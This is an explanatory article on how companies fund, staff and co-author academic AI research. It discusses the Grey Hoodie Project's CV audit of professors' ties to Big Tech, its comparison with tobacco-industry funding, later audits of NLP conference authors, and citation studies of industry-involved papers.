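# Industry influence on academic AI research and the case for teaching students about it

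## Who pays for AI research and who does it

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) takes place in universities, government laboratories and, increasingly, companies. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and their competitors fund universities, hire many of the people universities train, and own much of the computing power that large experiments need. A student who starts an AI degree today will probably work with a company's money or machines long before applying for a job there. Some researchers want teaching about how companies influence the field to be compulsory, and a few critics compare the technology companies with the tobacco firms that once paid for health research. Others think company money is mostly good for a very expensive science.

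An *industry tie* is a past or present link between a researcher and a company, through funding, employment or joint work. *Industry influence* is any effect that companies' money, jobs, data or equipment have on what researchers study, find or publish, whether or not anybody intended it. Ties are fairly easy to count, but influence is hard to demonstrate, and much of the argument on this subject goes wrong because people treat a count of ties as a measure of influence.

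### How companies and universities connect

The most familiar ways for companies to fund academic research are grants and gifts, and gifts usually carry fewer conditions. FutureTech, a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has grants from Accenture, Microsoft and IBM as well as from public and charitable funders. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, an article that warns about companies' influence on AI research, discloses these grants at the end.

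Companies also pay students directly. Google's PhD fellowships support doctoral students and pair them with a mentor at the company, and many students spend a summer as interns in a corporate laboratory, where they may write a paper with its staff. Companies also hire researchers after they finish their degrees. Some researchers leave the university, while others hold positions at both. Yann LeCun, for example, kept a professorship at New York University while leading AI research at Facebook.

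Conferences matter more in AI than in most sciences because researchers publish much of their best work there. Companies sponsor these conferences, and at NeurIPS, one of the largest, sponsors get exhibition space and use it to recruit.

The last channel is free computing credits, which are vouchers for time on a company's machines or for use of its AI models. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised $1 billion in support for US science, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*. Unlike cash, credits buy only what the donor offers.

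### Who builds the models and who hires the graduates

Companies produced 87 of the 95 "notable" AI models that appeared in 2025, or 91.6 percent, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Companies and universities jointly produced five, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

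Epoch AI, a research group, picks the "notable" models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or a high number of citations. Models that meet those criteria tend to be expensive to build, so the list leans towards organisations with large budgets. It is good evidence of who releases the most prominent systems, but only weak evidence of who does most of the research.

Universities produced 68.1 percent of AI publications in 2024 and companies produced 11.5 percent, according to Stanford HAI, which excluded papers whose authors' affiliations were unknown. Among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers, the number credited to industry alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. The 2024 figure may change because citations take time to build up, and the count leaves out joint papers, which have authors at both companies and universities. Google appears on seven of the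 100 papers for 2024, so at least one of those must be a collaboration. A falling count of company-only papers could mean that companies matter less, publish less of what they know, or publish more of their work with university partners.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced the longer history in *Science* in 2023. Their article, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, covers what they regard as the three main ingredients of modern AI research: computing power, large datasets and skilled people. At ten leading conferences, the share of papers with a company co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020, according to the later Brookings article, which draws on the same data. This figure and Stanford's 11.5 percent can both be right, because the 38 percent includes any paper with at least one company author and covers only leading conferences.

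Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies hired 21 percent of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70 percent in 2020. Over the same period, life-science companies hired roughly 30 to 40 percent of life-science PhDs. They also found that companies' hiring of AI professors had grown eightfold since 2006.

The trend for new PhDs has since turned. The education chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* carries figures from the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada:

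| Year | To companies | To universities | To government | Total | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 219 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

These totals leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other position. If they are included, the company share for 2024 is 62.75 percent. Companies took almost the same number of people in 2024 as in 2022, and nearly all of the growth was at universities. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the story of a "brain drain", and it does weaken the claim that the flow goes only one way. But about two in three new AI PhDs still went to companies. The figures also cover only a few hundred people a year in two countries, so a couple of strong hiring years at universities can change the percentages substantially.

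The gap in equipment is harder to close. In 2021, companies' models for a standard image-recognition test were on average 29 times larger than universities' models, and size is a rough guide to the computing power used. In Canada, which runs a national computing platform for academics, demand for the specialised chips used in AI rose 25-fold from 2013, and the platform could meet only about a fifth of it. According to Brookings, US federal agencies allocated about $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, roughly what Google had spent on a single laboratory, DeepMind, in 2019. Thompson told MIT's Sloan business school that academics were being priced out.

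The Brookings article questions whether basic science can be left to universities and product development to companies, because in AI the same piece of work is often both. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most current language models, in 2017. It was an advance in basic research, and companies were using it in products almost at once. Whoever dominates the applied work therefore also has a large influence on basic research. The example also counts in the companies' favour, since Google published the design and university researchers everywhere have built on it. The article also assumes that academics lean more towards the public interest, which none of these figures test.

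### What public money offers instead

The main American attempt to give academics an alternative is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, data, models and training for researchers and teachers. A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. A smaller pilot began in January 2024, with Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners, and is now becoming permanent (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*).

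In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced an operations centre for a national programme that connects researchers and educators with AI resources. The programme's pilot had by then reached about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the work with a partner centre at the University of Texas at Austin, under a five-year, $35 million award. The new centre will build a single national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers.

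GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says the award covers operations, management and coordination, but not research or the purchase of infrastructure. The computers have to come from federal agencies, universities and the pilot's private-sector partners. NSF counts more than 25 of these partners, some of them non-profit organisations. A separate NSF programme, announced in August 2026, puts $100 million into regional computing hubs, and industry is one of the intended partners there too. A professor who uses the public resource to avoid depending on companies may well end up on a company's hardware, although a public body would allocate the time.

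Much larger sums are going to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in scientific research, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The programme's purpose is to speed up science by using AI, which is different from paying academics to study AI itself.

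The programme also promotes ties with companies. Large teams that applied for one $293 million round of Genesis funding had to include a private-sector partner, and the government encouraged small teams to do the same, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Among the participants in the first 278 awards, companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, published by The Next Web, reports that the agencies chose those projects from more than 5,000 applications. It adds that the White House science office at the same time urged the government, in a report, to move research money away from universities and towards individual scientists and AI-ready systems.

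In October 2026, 11 firms pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, by Wilkinson's count. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*. The other six firms presumably account for the remaining $400 million. It is uncertain how much science the pledges will support, because the companies sell the same computing time to paying customers and, as Constantin notes, nobody has explained how they will set some of it aside for scientists.

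### Four ways influence can work

None of this yet shows that companies change what researchers do. They could in at least four ways, each of which leaves different traces.

Funded and unfunded researchers differ partly because companies choose whom to fund. A company that wants better speech recognition, for example, gives money to a professor who has worked on it for ten years. The professor carries on as before, and the money biases nobody's judgement. This selection can still change a whole field's direction over time, because the funded laboratory can take on more students, who go on to supervise students of their own.

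Researchers may also drop a topic that no company will support, or take up one that suits the equipment they can get, sometimes without realizing it. According to Today in the Markets, Ahmed said that many of the researchers the MIT team spoke to had abandoned lines of work because they lacked the computing power and engineers to compete with industry. These recollections from interviews don't show how common the experience is, but they suggest that the pressure can affect researchers whom no company pays.

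Companies can influence research by controlling access to what other researchers need. By Stanford HAI's count, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and 45 were available through an online interface run by the developer. Outside researchers can query a model through such an interface, but they often cannot find out how it was made, and the developer sets the terms of use. These limits rule out some research, though the company may have no opinion about that research.

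Many people think first of suppression, in which a company stops, delays or waters down a result it dislikes. It might use a contract that lets a sponsor review the manuscript, or refuse an employee permission to publish. Suppression is also the hardest form of influence to count, because databases don't include papers that were never released.

Counts of professors' industry ties and research topics don't show whether funding influenced their work. Suppose a department has 20 AI professors, ten of whom take company money. Eight of those ten work on language models, compared with two of the other ten. If the eight were already working on language models before their first grant, the difference is due to selection. If six of them switched afterwards, they may have adjusted to the funder, or they may have followed the rest of the field, which moved in the same direction after ChatGPT appeared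 in 2022. The counts would also be the same if all 20 depended on models that one company could withdraw tomorrow, or if one had withheld a result on a sponsor's orders. To distinguish these cases, an investigator needs the dates of the grants, the professors' earlier work, a comparison with similar unfunded researchers, and, for suppression, contracts or witnesses.

Counting researchers' ties to companies shows how many have a conflict of interest, a situation in which a private interest could bias a professional judgement, whether or not it does. That can be reason enough to ask for disclosure. But the count cannot show that anyone's judgement was biased, and it can overstate or understate industry's influence. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then a Microsoft employee, tested commercial face-recognition systems, including Microsoft's, and showed that such systems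 had racial and gender biases. A count of ties would classify their paper as linked to industry. It would classify a professor who took no company money as independent, even if they had given up on large models because they lacked chips.

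## Financial ties of professors and students, counted from their CVs

The best-known count of professors' industry ties is in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School. They went through the CVs and websites of computer science professors at four North American universities and recorded who had ever taken money from a large technology company. They also compared those companies with the tobacco industry.

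### Four departments and 14 companies

The brothers chose Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, which gave them one public and one private university near each coast. They excluded emeritus professors and anyone without a tenure-track research post, which left 267 people.

"Big Tech" in this study means 14 companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. Mohamed Abdalla explained the choice in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020). He and his brother asked researchers in his department which companies counted as Big Tech, and people other than the brothers voted on the final list. The list is a little odd, since it includes Element AI, a Montreal start-up, but not Oracle. The brothers are right, though, that a short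 list keeps the count low, because adding a company can only add ties.

The brothers asked whether each professor had won a grant or award from any of the 14 companies, received funding from one for any part of their graduate or postdoctoral training, or ever worked for one, including as a consultant, visiting researcher or intern. They recorded each answer as "yes", "no" or "unknown". "Unknown" meant that the professor's website gave too little information to decide. If a CV was available and mentioned no company money, they assumed it was complete and recorded "no".

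They also noted who worked on AI and who had published at least one paper on its ethics or social effects since 2015. In the table below, "direct funding" is a grant or award to the professor, and "any tie" also includes graduate funding and employment. The last column gives the range in which the true share could fall, depending on the unknowns.

| Group and question | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known | Possible range |
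|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| AI professors, direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Authors of ethics papers, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| All professors, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| AI professors, any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
| Authors of ethics papers, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

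The last row suggests that almost everyone who studies the ethics of AI at these universities has a financial history with the companies concerned. But ethics authors were no more likely than AI professors in general to have direct funding, at 58 percent in both groups. The brothers included the AI figures because companies' growing interest in all kinds of AI could explain why the ethics authors' share is higher than the 52 percent for computer science as a whole. Ethics authors were more likely than AI professors to have a tie of any kind, at 97 percent compared with 88 percent, but that gap comes to about three people out of 33.

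Google was the most common funder, with grants or awards to 44 professors, followed by Microsoft with 25, Amazon with 14, IBM and Facebook with 13 each, and Nvidia with nine. These counts add up to far more than 77, so many professors had money from more than one company.

The paper's breakdown of AI professors with any financial tie contains a copying error. The Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat the numbers from the breakdown for ethics authors, so the four universities add up to 103 professors instead of the stated 135. The version accepted for the 2021 conference still has the mistake. The totals are probably right, since they match the 135 AI professors counted for direct funding. If so, the two rows should together show 37 professors with ties, five without and 20 unknown. The error doesn't affect the headline results, but it makes the Stanford and Berkeley figures for AI professors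 in that table unreliable.

### The professors nobody could classify

The 52 percent figure covers only the 149 professors with a usable public record. The share among all 267 professors could be anywhere from 29 percent (77 professors), if none of the other 118 ever had a grant from the 14 companies, to 73 percent (195 professors), if all of them did.

The true figure is close to 52 percent only if professors whose websites give little information are about as likely to have had company money as those whose websites give more. If they were half as likely, about 30 of these 118 professors would have had some, and the share across the four departments would fall to 40 percent.

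The bias could go either way. Professors who win many grants may keep fuller CVs, which would make 52 percent too high. Others may leave company money off their CVs. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), researchers with tech funding regularly fail to disclose it, perhaps because they consider it irrelevant to their choice of research. If CVs have the same gaps, some of the 72 "no" entries are wrong as well, and the true share could be higher than even 73 percent.

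The low ends of the ranges are the safest numbers in the study because they count every unknown professor as having no tie. At least 47 percent of the professors in these departments and 65 percent of the ethics authors had ties to Big Tech. Such ties were therefore common at these four universities, but Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from elite departments.

The study also records the same "yes" for a summer internship 20 years ago as for a large grant last year. The published results give neither dates nor amounts, so they can't be used to rule out selection.

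Mohamed Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that people were puzzled when he said he had counted graduate funding. He counted it to show how many professors had spent time around Silicon Valley's ideas about ethics, often before they had formed their own. He doesn't think a Microsoft scholarship decides what a professor studies 20 years later. He discloses in the paper that he interned at Google in 2017, which counts as a tie by the same measure.

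The brothers ran a smaller check on *Nature* and *Science*. They searched both journals for commentary on machine learning that used words such as "fairness", "bias" and "ethics", and found 17 pieces on the social effects of AI by academics or company researchers. Ten of the 17, or 59 percent, had at least one author with a past financial link to one of the companies. One piece more or less would move that figure by about six points, but *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) repeats it as 59 percent of such papers in "top journals" without giving the sample size. The faculty figures have also been overstated. The technology news site VentureBeat reported in December 2020 that nearly 60 percent of faculty with known funding had taken Big Tech money, which is true of the AI professors but not of the whole group.

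### The comparison with tobacco companies

The paper's name is adapted from Project Whitecoat, a tobacco-industry programme for recruiting sympathetic scientists. Abdalla explained that the name refers to grey hoodies because computer scientists are more likely to wear them. Abdalla and Abdalla used the historical literature to identify four aims behind tobacco companies' funding of universities, and looked for a parallel to each in the technology industry.

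Tobacco companies wanted to look responsible, so in 1954, two years after *Reader's Digest* ran an article linking smoking to lung cancer, they published a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers declaring people's health their first concern. They also set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 reported spending more than $130 million on independent research. Most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually decided which proposals to fund, and they rejected any that accepted that smoking was dangerous.

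The brothers' main parallel is the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others founded in 2016 to study good practice. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had seen no sign that the partnership changed how its member companies behaved. The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing large companies takes time.

Tobacco companies also used money to influence universities. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at Toronto's law faculty after its students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The tech examples here mostly involve conference sponsorship. Abdalla worries that organisers will avoid upsetting a sponsor even without being asked. Researchers have found that symposia on second-hand smoke were more skewed and of lower quality when tobacco companies paid for them.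 Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that nobody can make the same comparison for AI because there are no events without a tech sponsor.

Tobacco companies also aimed to steer individual scientists' research. They paid for studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping birds as pets, and attacked scientists who worked against them. They took out newspaper advertisements against Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, and worked with politicians to cut off his federal funding.

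The CV counts are the brothers' main evidence about the tech industry. Abdalla's explanation of how the influence works doesn't assume malice. He says people senior enough to award a company's grants have usually worked there for years and share its outlook, so they find proposals that fit it more convincing. Professors who need grants to get tenure notice which proposals win money and adjust their research questions. This is plausible, but the counts don't show how often it happens.

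The last aim was to find academics who were already sympathetic to the industry. Under Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous tobacco links who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. For the tech industry, the brothers cite a report that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. They also mention a George Mason University law professor whose research Google had indirectly funded. He criticised competition investigations of Google and then joined the Federal Trade Commission, which later dropped its case against the company. In the interview Abdalla called this example weak. Google may have selected the professor for his views, the funding may have led him to hold them, or neither may be true. The same uncertainty applies to most examples of this kind.

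### How far the comparison holds

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge several limits. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents. The brothers had no comparable files from technology companies, so they say they cannot prove intent and do not claim it. The harms are also less clear. It is easier to point to a death from smoking than to show that a recommendation algorithm damages democracy, and people generally think technology companies have done more good than harm. Often the company only supplies a tool, such as face recognition, that somebody else uses.

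The missing documents weaken the comparison most. An investigator would have learned very little from a list of who received tobacco grants. Jurors in a 1990 product liability trial in Mississippi saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the Council for Tobacco Research had supported, presented as evidence of the industry's good character. The damaging evidence was about which proposals the industry's lawyers had refused and why. A CV audit produces a similar list, which could result from generous funding of good science or from a programme to keep certain questions from being studied.

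The brothers admit that they chose tobacco partly because people dislike it. When they showed early drafts to colleagues, many reacted defensively and said that peer review would catch any bias. The brothers answered that medicine and public health also have peer review and don't treat it as a solution. They found that readers engaged more critically with the argument once it mentioned tobacco. The comparison may be good teaching, but readers' dislike of tobacco isn't evidence about Google. Williams (2021) reports in *The paper has been very divisive*, a *New Statesman* interview, that academics at another conference had rejected the paper as "conspiratorial".

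Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that critics often make a simpler objection, that researchers know who pays them and can allow for it, and that some company employees openly criticise their employers' products. He replied that research in other fields contradicts this. One example is the funding effect in drug trials, where company-sponsored studies tend to favour the company's product. He also pointed out that Google itself had dismissed a critical report on its funding of academics because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group behind it.

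Rediet Abebe, who was about to join Berkeley's faculty and had decided to refuse Google's money, put the concern differently in remarks that VentureBeat reported. She said that one person might keep funding and research apart, but if many people take money from the same source, the community will drift towards work that serves it. Pointing to honest researchers does less to answer this concern, because it doesn't accuse any individual of dishonesty. Abebe was predicting how the field's research agenda would change over time, which a one-off count of CVs can't test.

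### What the brothers recommended

Abdalla and Abdalla end with four steps that they thought universities and researchers could take at once:

- Every researcher should publish complete funding information online, including past affiliations.
- Universities should publish their position on whether Big Tech may fund researchers directly, and on what terms.
- People in AI ethics should discuss the future of the field and its dealings with industry, including whether to accept outside funding at all.
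- Computer science should actively seek out people who disagree with it.

None of these is a course for students. The fourth comes closest, though it concerns whom the field listens to rather than what it teaches. The brothers also propose larger institutional changes. They want financial independence to be a requirement for anyone who claims to study technology's effects on society, and they suggest moving AI ethics out of computer science departments, much as bioethics separated from medicine and biology. Williams reports that Abdalla also proposed a central body to manage companies' funding of elite universities, but wasn't optimistic that senior computer scientists would accept it.

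He prefers rules to personal choice because whoever refuses the money first loses out. If only scrupulous researchers turn it down, they will have fewer grants and worse chances of a permanent job, and the field will be left to people with fewer scruples. A student who learned about this in class would still face the same incentives.

Parts of the first recommendation have since appeared in practice. NeurIPS began requiring authors to state financial conflicts of interest in 2020. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist on which authors must disclose current and past funding, free computing time or model access, jobs, shares and relatives who work for companies with an interest in language models. They must disclose these ties whether or not they think the ties affected their work. One author listed a job at a bank, and another declared that a Swiss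 public grant had covered about $70 of model access. These disclosures give more detail than the Abdallas could find for many professors, but they accompany a single paper and do not give a researcher's full history.

### Authors at a language-processing conference

Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) later audited a more international group for *The Elephant in the Room*, a study of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They picked one author at random from each paper at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference, never using the same person twice. This gave them 701 people, all of whom they emailed to offer a chance to correct the record or withdraw. Nine withdrew and the team dropped 11 whom it couldn't reach, leaving 681.

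| | US | China | Europe | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty who had received industry funding | 72% | 69% | 38% | 66% |
| Students with a company scholarship or internship | 81% | 75% | 65% | 74% |
| Authors who currently worked with a company | 35% | 31% | 19% | 30% |

The first two rows again leave out people with no usable record online. They also count money from any company, while the earlier study counted money from only 14 companies, so the 66 percent for faculty here and the 52 percent for the four departments don't show that company funding grew between the two studies. The groups differ too. The 66 percent is for faculty who had just published at a leading conference, while the 52 percent is for whole departments, including professors who don't work on AI.

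To check their coding, Abdalla and colleagues had another team member look up 20 of the authors again. The two sets of answers agreed in 85 percent of cases on whether somebody had a company grant, but in only 71 percent on whether somebody had done a company internship, so the student figures are rougher than the faculty ones. In most disagreements, one person had found a tie and the other had written "unknown", so the researchers were more likely to miss ties than to record false ones.

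European professors were about half as likely as American ones to have received company money, but the gap between European and American students was much smaller. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that younger Europeans may be more open to industry funding, or more dependent on it, though they say one conference is not enough to establish a trend. The gaps may also differ simply because the two rows measure different things. A student in Europe can spend a summer at an American company without any change in how European universities fund their professors.

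Company involvement is close to a normal part of training for students who publish at the top conference, who made up about 37 percent of the sample.

### Company authors on 78,000 papers

The same team searched the ACL's online archive of its conference and journal papers for authors with company affiliations. This let them look at change over time, which the CVs couldn't show. They processed 78,187 papers from 1965 to 2022 and matched the affiliations against the 100 largest technology companies on a New York Stock Exchange list. OpenAI and Hugging Face are missing from that list because neither was publicly traded.

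The share of papers with at least one author from these companies rose from 5 percent in 2017 to 14 percent by 2022. The increase was largest at the leading conferences. At ACL, the share rose from 5 percent in 2013–2015 to 20 percent in 2019–2021, and at EMNLP it rose from 3 percent to about a quarter over the same period.

Companies sometimes published on topics that fit their products, such as machine translation for Google's parent, Alphabet, and dialogue systems for Salesforce, but Microsoft published on all 15 of the most common topics. Many of the closest partnerships were between institutions near each other, such as Microsoft and the University of Washington. Both patterns seem to result more from ordinary business and geography than from a plan to influence anybody, but they may still affect which topics get attention.

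The share of papers with industry authors depends heavily on which affiliations count as industry. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers from the same archive and counted every affiliation that looked like a for-profit company. It found at least one company author on 27.65 percent of papers since 2000, with a peak of 36 percent in 2022, a year for which Abdalla and colleagues found 14 percent. Both counts show a marked rise in the late 2010s, so the trend is much more certain than any single percentage.

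Only 1,574 of Bosten and Kleinberg's 16,226 industry papers had company authors alone. About 90 percent also had an author from a university or another organisation outside industry. A rule that kept companies and universities apart would therefore affect far more papers than companies wrote on their own.

Bosten and Kleinberg described every paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest, without suggesting that anybody acted on it. They noted that ACL's code of ethics did not require authors to declare such conflicts, although the same researchers have to do so when they publish in journals, and proposed adding a checkbox to the submission form. Abdalla and colleagues had asked for something more ambitious, a standard database of researchers' links with companies, modelled on ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent identification number. Such a database would have resolved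 most of the 118 unknowns in the first audit. It would not cover money that goes to a whole department, which can put pressure on professors who have no company grants of their own.

A count from CVs also wouldn't record which tools researchers depend on. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2024) surveyed 100 papers from EMNLP 2022 and found that they cited industry's models and other contributions at least three times as often as expected.

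Nobody seems to have repeated the CV audit of AI professors since 2023. Researchers have studied papers instead. For example, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) counted industry-funded papers at ten AI conferences in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. The closest recent equivalent to the audit, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), covers another field. It checked authors' industry ties by hand and found them in half of the papers, though only one in five papers mentioned any.

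## Company authors, company funding and citations in AI papers

Counting papers avoids some of the problems with CVs. A paper usually lists its authors' employers and often names its funders, and its citations show roughly how much other researchers use it. But a company can be involved in a paper in several ways. Three studies that counted different kinds of involvement found it in between 7 and 20 percent of papers.

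### Authors, funders and acknowledgements

For *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) downloaded the 2015 to 2019 papers from three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, and were able to search 10,772 of them. Their script looked for 34 company names and a shorter set of academic terms, such as "University", in the part of each paper that lists the authors' employers. Oddly, the company list includes Data61, which belongs to Australia's national science agency, and at first it also included the Vector Institute, a Toronto non-profit, but not OpenAI.

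Companies increased their presence at these conferences by working with academics. The share of joint papers rose by about 3.6 percentage points a year, while the share written by company staff alone hardly changed. The share of purely academic papers fell by 2.9 points a year.

The script then searched the acknowledgements of the purely academic papers for the same company names. Between 15 and 20 percent of the papers mentioned at least one of these companies, with no clear trend over the five years. Like the CV audit, this count doesn't separate large grants from internships.

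Only three of the more than 10,000 papers contained an explicit conflict of interest statement. This is partly because NeurIPS did not yet ask for such statements, and few authors include them unasked. The search would also have missed statements that used other words, such as "competing interests". Still, readers could learn little about the authors' finances from the papers themselves.

Three conferences are a narrow sample of a large field. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, Färber and Tampakis (2023) used the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly work, to study AI papers published in journals and at conferences of every rank from 2012 to 2021. They matched the authors' employers with a register of research organisations, which left about 72,000 academic papers, 3,800 joint papers by academics and companies, and 1,500 company papers.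 Only 7 percent of these had a company author. They had to leave out about a quarter of the papers they started with because the database listed no employer for any author.

Gnewuch and colleagues studied who funded AI papers rather than who wrote them. They analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences using Scopus, another database of publications, which extracts the names of funders from acknowledgements. They counted a funder as a company if it was neither public nor non-profit, so the group includes companies of any size, even though the paper's title refers to "Big Tech".

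By this measure, companies funded 0.6 percent of papers in 1998, 4 percent in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded 10 percent of papers, public bodies and non-profits funded 51 percent, and the rest had no recorded funder.

| Study | Papers | What counts as company involvement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff and Meding | Academic papers at three conferences, 2015–2019 | A company's name in the acknowledgements | 15–20% |
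| Färber and Tampakis | Journals and conferences, 2012–2021 | At least one author at a company | 7% |
| Färber and Tampakis | Five leading AI conferences | At least one author at a company | 19% |
| Gnewuch and colleagues | Ten leading AI conferences, 2018–2022 | A company among the recorded funders | 10% |

The two middle rows use the same database and the same definition, but the share rises from 7 to 19 percent when the sample is limited to leading conferences. Most of the alarming percentages in this debate describe these conferences, where companies publish much more than they do elsewhere.

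Measures of industry involvement also depend on whether they count authorship or funding. A company engineer can co-author a paper the company didn't fund, and a company grant can pay for a paper with no company author. Gnewuch and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because authors forget to name funders, and because companies also help with data, models and computing time that may never appear as funding. Their sample excludes NeurIPS because they couldn't match it in Scopus.

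More recent counts vary just as widely. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) puts the rate of collaboration with industry at around 25 percent in the general AI field. It lists China's SenseTime among the leading company partners in that field and Google as the leader in machine learning. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which takes affiliations from the papers' PDFs, places Microsoft's Asian laboratory and Alibaba at the top of its company list and Google seventh. A count limited to the best-known American firms would miss much of this work.

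Joint papers by academics and company researchers may be common at conferences, but most academics still write mainly with other academics. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected about 127,000 AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2021 to 2025. In every major subfield, they found far fewer joint papers than they would expect if authors teamed up at random. Random mixing is an unrealistic standard, because researchers in any science tend to work with nearby colleagues, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that universities and companies have merged into one research community.

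### How a few papers pull up the average

All three studies found that papers with company involvement receive more citations. Hagendorff and Meding compared papers from the same conference and year. In their model, company papers received about 2.7 times as many citations as academic papers (a difference of 0.985 on a logarithmic scale), and joint papers received about 1.7 times as many.

In Färber and Tampakis's broader sample, company papers averaged 83.6 citations, joint papers about 70 and academic papers about 17. These averages can be misleading because most papers get very few citations and a handful get thousands. Google's 2018 paper on BERT, an early language model, had more than 15,000. Across 1,500 company papers, that paper alone adds ten citations to the average.

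To limit the effect of such hits, they also calculated a percentile score. They ranked all the papers by citations and gave each one between one and six points. A paper in the bottom half got one point, and a paper in the next quarter got two. Papers from the 75th to the 90th percentile got three, those up to the 95th got four, those up to the 99th got five, and the top 1 percent got six. A group's score is the average of its papers' points, so papers picked at random would be expected to score:

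0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.01 × 6 = 1.91

Academic papers scored 1.91, which was almost inevitable because they made up 93 percent of the sample. Company papers scored 2.34 and joint papers 2.67. BERT got six points, the same as any other paper in the top 1 percent, so the higher scores of company and joint papers don't come only from a few famous papers. Companies on their own produced the biggest hits, but joint papers did well more consistently and so overtook company papers on this measure.

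Färber and Tampakis ran the same calculations for five leading AI conferences and for electrical engineering:

| Field and group | Papers | Mean citations | Median citations | Percentile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conferences, academic | 19,800 | 24 | 5 | 1.88 |
| AI conferences, company | 1,200 | 80 | 5 | 2.11 |
| AI conferences, joint | 3,300 | 38 | 8 | 2.21 |
| Engineering, academic | 110,000 | 8 | 2 | 1.98 |
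| Engineering, company | 6,000 | 7 | 2 | 1.95 |
| Engineering, joint | 6,000 | 10 | 3 | 2.24 |

Company papers at the AI conferences have a mean of 80 citations and academic papers a mean of 24, but both groups have a median of 5. A typical company paper at a leading conference therefore attracts no more citations than a typical academic one. The means differ because the most cited company papers have more citations than the most cited academic papers.

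A few companies account for most of this lead. Google wrote about one in seven of the company papers in the broad sample and received more than half of their citations. Google, Microsoft and Facebook together received almost 80 percent. When Färber and Tampakis removed Google's papers, the average for company papers fell from 83.6 citations to 41.3. Without the three most productive companies, it fell to 24.3, compared with about 17 for academic papers, which eliminated roughly nine-tenths of the gap. The remaining gap suggests that other companies also have a modest advantage.

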